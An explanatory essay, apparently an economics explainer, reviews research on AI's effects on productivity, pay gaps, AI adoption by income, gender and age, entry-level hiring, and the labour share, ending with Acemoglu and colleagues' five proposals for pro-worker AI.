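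*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) forecasts that AI will raise productivity by 0.7% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year. Acemoglu took the average of the 40% saving in the writing experiment and the 14% gain in customer support, which gave a labour-cost saving of 27%. Labour accounts for about 57% of the cost of the affected tasks, so the total cost saving is 0.27 × 0.57, or 15.4%. He estimated that AI could affect about 20% of the economy's tasks and that using it would be worthwhile for 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Multiplying 15.4% by 4.6% gives the 0.7% gain.

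The result depends heavily on the 4.6%. If firms used AI for the whole 20%, the same calculation would give about 3.1%. Acemoglu took the 23% from a study of computer vision, AI that interprets images, and models have become much more capable since. The calculation also leaves out new products and any faster scientific progress. The forecast was reasonable given the evidence available in early 2024.

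OECD economists were also cautious in a VoxEU column that year, *Should AI stay or should AI go?* They thought the gains on individual tasks were promising but were unsure whether these would add up to lasting growth. In another VoxEU column, Masayuki Morikawa used surveys in Japan to examine the question. Estimating the economy-wide gain from survey data depends on how much AI helps each user, how many people use it and for how much of their work.

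*AI adoption and the productivity promise* (Sondermann, 2026), by economists at the European Central Bank (ECB), gives newer figures of this kind from a survey in 11 euro area countries. According to Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026), the median user reported saving three hours a week, or 7.7% of working time. Only 48.8% of workers both used AI and saved time with it, so the saving across all workers was about 3.8% (0.488 × 7.7%). Writing or debugging code saved almost eight hours a week, but only about 8% of workers used AI for that.

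The time savings European workers reported in 2026 are already three times what Acemoglu expected for the whole decade. His figures imply that AI would save about 1.2% of labour costs across the economy (0.27 × 4.6%). The comparison is loose because his forecast was for the United States and people may misjudge how much time they save. Combining the median saving with the share of users also understates the total if a small group saves far more than everyone else, as the ECB economists found.

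Saved time raises productivity only if people use it to produce something. A second ECB article, *AI, jobs and prices* (Meyer, 2026), covers a June 2026 survey that included questions about output. EconoTimes' *Euro Area AI Users Report Completing More Work as Reviews Limit Gains* (2026) reports that 56% of AI users said they completed more work and 47% said their work had improved. Users who saw no increase most often blamed the extra time they spent reviewing what the AI had produced. Programmers faced the same bottleneck, but this survey covered all kinds of work. It had no question about how many hours the reviewing took.

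Evidence from firms is mixed. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) describes an ECB study that found no significant overall difference in productivity between firms that used AI and firms that didn't, though technology firms that used it were more likely to report higher productivity. An ECB paper on euro area firms found that AI users were more productive, but this may be because productive firms are quicker to adopt AI. About 70% of firms in that paper used AI to some degree and only 7% described their use as significant, so a large effect on the average firm would be surprising.

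Estimates of how much AI will add to productivity growth over ten years still range from 0.1% to 3.4% a year, according to an ECB summary reported by Cyprus Mail. The ECB's own research puts the gain for the euro area at about 0.35 percentage points a year, five times Acemoglu's figure. At that rate, the economy would be about 3.6% more productive after a decade.

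## Whether narrower performance gaps mean narrower pay gaps

Suppose a company employs ten novice support agents, and an AI tool raises each one's output from two cases an hour to 2.6, as in the earlier example. If customers still bring 20 cases an hour, eight novices are enough, and the company can let two go or not replace two who quit. If the number of cases grows by 30%, to 26 an hour, the company still needs all ten.

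Pay could change too. Say novices earn $20 an hour and experts, who resolve three cases an hour with or without the tool, earn $30. Before the tool, a case costs $10 in wages whoever handles it. Afterwards, a novice's case costs $7.69 and an expert's still costs $10, so the company has a reason to prefer novices. Competition could remove the difference by raising novices' pay to $26 or lowering experts' pay to about $23. Either change would cut the experts' pay advantage from 50% to 15%, but only the first would raise novices' pay.

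The experiments that found narrower performance gaps can't show which of these things happens. Researchers gave workers a tool and measured their output, so, as Lichtinger points out, they couldn't observe an employer cutting a job or never advertising it. Everyone in such an experiment does the same task, whereas in a law firm the juniors draft memos and the partners look after clients. Juniors might improve most in a memo-writing experiment and still lose out if partners let AI write the memos.

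AI could also narrow pay gaps by letting more people into well-paid occupations, an effect the experiments miss. In a model by Lichtinger and Seyed Mahdi Hosseini, the predicted productivity gains widened wage differences, while lower barriers to entry narrowed them. Which effect is larger probably varies between occupations.

### Who uses AI

Lower earners have to use AI to gain from it, and so far they use it less. *Who Benefits From AI?* (Bailey 2026) cites US Census data showing that 77% of adults in households earning $150,000 or more had used AI in the previous two months, compared with 42% in households earning under $25,000.

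This difference in AI use could cancel much of the levelling seen in experiments. If AI raised output by 30% for the 42% of low earners who used it and by 15% for the 77% of high earners who used it, the average gain would be 12.6% across all low earners and 11.6% across all high earners.

Use of generative AI varies with gender, education and age as well as income. Gambacorta, Jappelli and Oliviero (2025), in *Exploring household adoption and usage of generative AI*, analysed a survey of about 5,000 Italians from April 2024, in which just over a third had used generative AI in the previous year. Among people who had heard of it, men were almost 8 percentage points more likely to have used it than otherwise similar women. Graduates were 12 points more likely to have used it than people who had not finished high school, and adults under 35 were over 30 points more likely than those over 65.

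*The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (Humlum and Vestergaard 2024) reports on a survey of 18,000 people in Denmark in 11 occupations where ChatGPT could save a lot of time, including law, journalism and software development. Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used it for work. The gap was still 12 points between men and women with similar tasks in the same workplace.

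Danish women were about as optimistic as men about how much time ChatGPT could save, but they were more likely to face obstacles to using it, above all a need for training. The researchers told randomly selected workers how much time experts thought ChatGPT would save them. These workers revised their estimates but did not use ChatGPT more in the following two weeks.

In the Danish results, younger and less experienced workers used ChatGPT more, which supports the idea that it narrows gaps. But among people of similar age and experience, the better-paid were more likely to use it.

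### Whether AI raises its users' pay

Employed Italians who used generative AI earned 1.8% to 2.2% more than non-users of similar age, sex and education, even within the same sector and type of occupation. Gambacorta and colleagues compare this difference to the return on an extra half-year of schooling but acknowledge that AI may not have caused the difference. For example, an ambitious accountant might try ChatGPT early and also win promotions that she would have won without it.

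Economists had the same argument about computers. People who used one at work in the early 1990s earned considerably more than people who didn't. In 1997 John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke showed that German workers who used pencils also earned more, which nobody would attribute to the pencils. Gambacorta and colleagues cite this paper for the size of the computer premium, which is about ten times their own figure. But DiNardo and Pischke wrote it to question whether computers had caused the premium.

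Following the same people over time is a better test. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, matched a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers in the same 11 occupations to official Danish records of monthly pay. Users whose employers encouraged AI chatbots earned about 9% more than comparable non-users, and other users earned about 4% more. Both gaps already existed before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and had barely changed since. Data from 2024 alone would therefore have made it look as if using AI raised pay.

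Humlum and Vestergaard rule out average effects above 2% on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. They found no detectable effect even among people who reported saving more than an hour a day, roughly an eighth of their working time. Most workers in these occupations negotiate pay every year, so employers had chances to give them raises. Workers may have overestimated the time they saved, or accepted easier work instead of higher pay.

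AI did give some users entirely new tasks, about 8% of them where employers took no initiative on AI and roughly 17% where employers promoted it. Lawyers wrote policies on AI use, marketers prompted chatbots for product descriptions, and teachers checked homework for AI-written text. Checking homework for AI-written text is a new task in the sense Acemoglu and colleagues use, but it's hard to see why a school would pay more for it.

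AI users were also more likely to have moved into a new occupation. Earnings for those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than for other employed Danes, which fits the idea that AI helps people enter better-paid work. However, the comparison group includes everyone who stayed in the same occupation, and people often change occupation because the new job pays more, so the figure doesn't separate the benefit of AI from the benefit of moving.

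Comparing users with non-users would also miss any effect that AI had on both. If chatbots made it easier to become a marketer, pay might fall for all marketers, including those who didn't use chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard looked for signs of this and found that the 11 occupations' combined share of Danish earnings had stayed at about 20%. This is good evidence that chatbots had little effect on pay up to December 2024. It is much weaker evidence about 2026, because employers have since gained access to autonomous agents.

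### Which occupations AI affects

The Danish study compares people within occupations, but much of pay inequality is between occupations. Economists usually study AI's effect on that inequality by measuring each occupation's exposure to AI. del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) reviewed the measures from several studies and found growing agreement among them that high-wage jobs are the most exposed.

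In the VoxEU column *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Albanesi, Dias da Silva and colleagues (2023) examined employment in AI-exposed occupations in 16 European countries from 2011 to 2019. One of their two exposure measures links progress in AI to the abilities each occupation requires, and the other is based on how much the wording of AI patents overlaps with job descriptions. Moving up a quarter of the exposure ranking was associated with a 2.6% or 4.3% larger share of employment, depending on the measure, so an occupation with 2% of all jobs would have ended up with slightly under 2.1%.

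The growth was concentrated in occupations with highly educated workers, and it was about twice as strong in those with younger workers. But Albanesi and colleagues found no significant effect on wages with one measure and slightly slower wage growth with the other.

The period ended three years before ChatGPT, when AI mostly meant tools for tasks such as recognising images or detecting fraud. Skilled occupations might also have been growing for other reasons. The column is evidence that jobs exposed to AI don't necessarily disappear, but it can't show how generative AI affects them.

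In *The rise of generative AI*, Auer, Köpfer and Švéda (2024) simulated AI of increasing ability across 711 American occupations. They assumed that AI can affect a skill only if it is used at a computer and is easy enough for the AI. Weak AI could affect about 7% of skills at every wage level. The most capable AI they focused on could affect up to 45% of skills in the best-paid quarter of occupations and about 26% in the worst-paid quarter.

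The authors conclude that AI would increase inequality, even if it narrows performance gaps. They separate an occupation's core skills from its side skills. AI that does the accounts gives a doctor more time for patients, but it can replace a bookkeeper, whose core skill is accounting. In the best-paid quarter of occupations, capable AI could perform 62% of side skills but only 20% of core skills. In the worst-paid quarter, it could perform about 25% of each.

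Because the difference in core skills is small (20% against 25%), the forecast of rising inequality relies heavily on the assumption that well-paid workers benefit when AI takes over their side skills. But if each doctor can see more patients, a hospital might employ fewer doctors, just as the support company might keep only eight novices. Auer and colleagues also note that the advantage of well-paid workers would fade once AI could do the hardest core skills, and AI has improved much since they wrote.

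RFBerlin's *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?* summarises a more hopeful model by Fenella Carpena and Simon Galle. In it, poorer groups gain more from generative AI on average than richer ones, unlike in earlier waves of technology. The outcome depends a lot on how easily people can move to other occupations when demand shifts. A bookkeeper who can quickly become a payroll adviser is much better placed than one who has to start again at the bottom.

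### Entry-level hiring

If employers use AI to get by with fewer novices, young workers should be among the first affected. Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the customer-support study, and two colleagues found evidence of this in American payroll records. After ChatGPT's release, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed jobs, according to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026). Hosseini and Lichtinger also found that junior employment fell at firms that adopted AI relative to firms that didn't, while senior employment hardly changed. The fall was mostly because the adopters hired fewer juniors.

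Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline among young Danes in exposed occupations, but it was no steeper at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. The two teams identified adopters differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. Hosseini and Lichtinger counted firms as adopters if they advertised jobs involving generative AI. Such firms are probably making larger changes than firms that only tell staff to try a chatbot, and they may also be reorganising for reasons unrelated to AI.

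The timing suggests that AI did not cause the whole decline. Iscenko and Millet found that in American occupations highly exposed to AI, advertisements for junior and senior jobs had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT was released. A general hiring slowdown can hurt young people most even if employers treat juniors and seniors alike, because more young people are looking for their first job. Many exposed jobs are also easy to do from home, and *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites research by Lambert and Schindler in which the link between AI and junior hiring weakened once they accounted for remote work.

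More recent figures look less like a general slowdown. American advertisements for entry-level jobs fell by 7.5% in the year to May 2026, while those for senior jobs rose by 14.7%, according to data from the job site Indeed in *The Capability Transfer* (2026). These figures cover all kinds of work, so they can't establish that AI caused the split. In 2026, the ECB judged that there was not yet enough evidence to attribute weak youth employment specifically to AI or remote work.

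*Will AI Replace Juniors?* reports that managers expected AI to reduce their hiring of both junior and experienced staff over the next two years. In an experiment, these managers were less willing to use AI instead of hiring an entry-level worker when the tasks were complex, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. Juniors who get difficult work early may therefore be safer than those who spend their first years on routine tasks, though employers have usually given beginners routine tasks because they are still learning.

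### The share that goes to workers

Pay gaps between workers can narrow while workers as a group receive less of what the economy produces. In *AI and the Distribution of Income Between Capital and Labour*, a VoxEU column, Minniti, Prettner and colleagues study 238 regions of 21 European countries between 2000 and 2017. They report that where the intensity of AI patenting doubled, the labour share tended to be 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower. In a region with an income of €100 billion, that would shift €0.5 billion to €1.6 billion a year from workers to owners of capital.

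High- and medium-skilled workers lost the most, mainly because their wages were held back. Low-skilled workers lost less because modest growth in their employment partly offset weak wages. Measured pay inequality might have fallen in such a region even though no group did well.

These results are based on patents, which show where people invent AI, but a region can use a great deal of AI without inventing any. Places with many AI patents may also have unusually profitable technology companies, which would lower the labour share even if AI replaced nobody. Like the column on European occupations, this one covers a period before generative AI. Minniti and colleagues are right that owners can capture the gains from new technology, but their data can't show how much of the gain from ChatGPT or its successors will go to owners.

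### Five proposals for pro-worker AI

In their 2023 VoxEU column, Acemoglu and colleagues propose five ways for governments to steer AI towards helping workers. They think companies automate too much, partly because of taxes and partly because managers like machines that work consistently and can't organise against them.

Their first proposal is to tax labour and equipment equally. The American tax code taxes hiring people more heavily than buying software to replace them. Suppose a worker costs $50,000 before tax and software that does the same job costs $52,000. If taxes add 15% to the wage and 5% to the software, the worker costs $57,500 and the software $54,600, so the company buys the software even though it uses more resources. Equal taxes would reverse that decision. They would make no difference if AI could do the job for a tenth of the wage, so the proposal works best against automation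 that saves very little. Minniti and colleagues would go further and replace some taxes on labour with higher taxes on pollution, land and consumption.

Acemoglu and colleagues also want workers, who live with the consequences, to have a say in how employers use AI. At a minimum, they would restrict poorly tested AI in hiring, firing and surveillance. These restrictions would protect people from bad tools but do less for workers whose employer needs fewer staff because its AI works well.

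A third proposal is public funding for AI that complements people, on the grounds that private research leans towards automation. The funding would concentrate on education, healthcare and training for skilled trades, where the authors see plenty of opportunities. It would follow the example of the US Department of Defense, which used competitions and investment to speed up the development of self-driving cars.

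The remaining proposals concern the government's own expertise. A central AI division would advise the many agencies whose work AI affects, from transport to defence. Experts independent of technology companies would also assess whether products marketed as helping workers are good enough for publicly funded schools and hospitals. Technology companies can pay far more than a government, which Acemoglu and colleagues see as another reason to create a prestigious federal service to attract talented people.

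Gans complained that he could not tell what pro-worker AI was. This is a serious objection to the funding and certification proposals, because officials would have to decide which products qualify. The customer-support tool would probably qualify, since it raised novices' output and seems to have taught them something. But an employer could use the same tool to cut a team from ten to eight, and an official could not tell from inspecting the software whether that would happen.

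That depends largely on demand. In another VoxEU column, *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf give demand more attention and argue that the right combination of monetary and fiscal policy is crucial if AI is to benefit workers. Governments and central banks can support total spending, so that people who lose one job have a better chance of finding another. But they can't make customers spend the extra money on software support, so two of the ten novices may still have to find a different kind of work.
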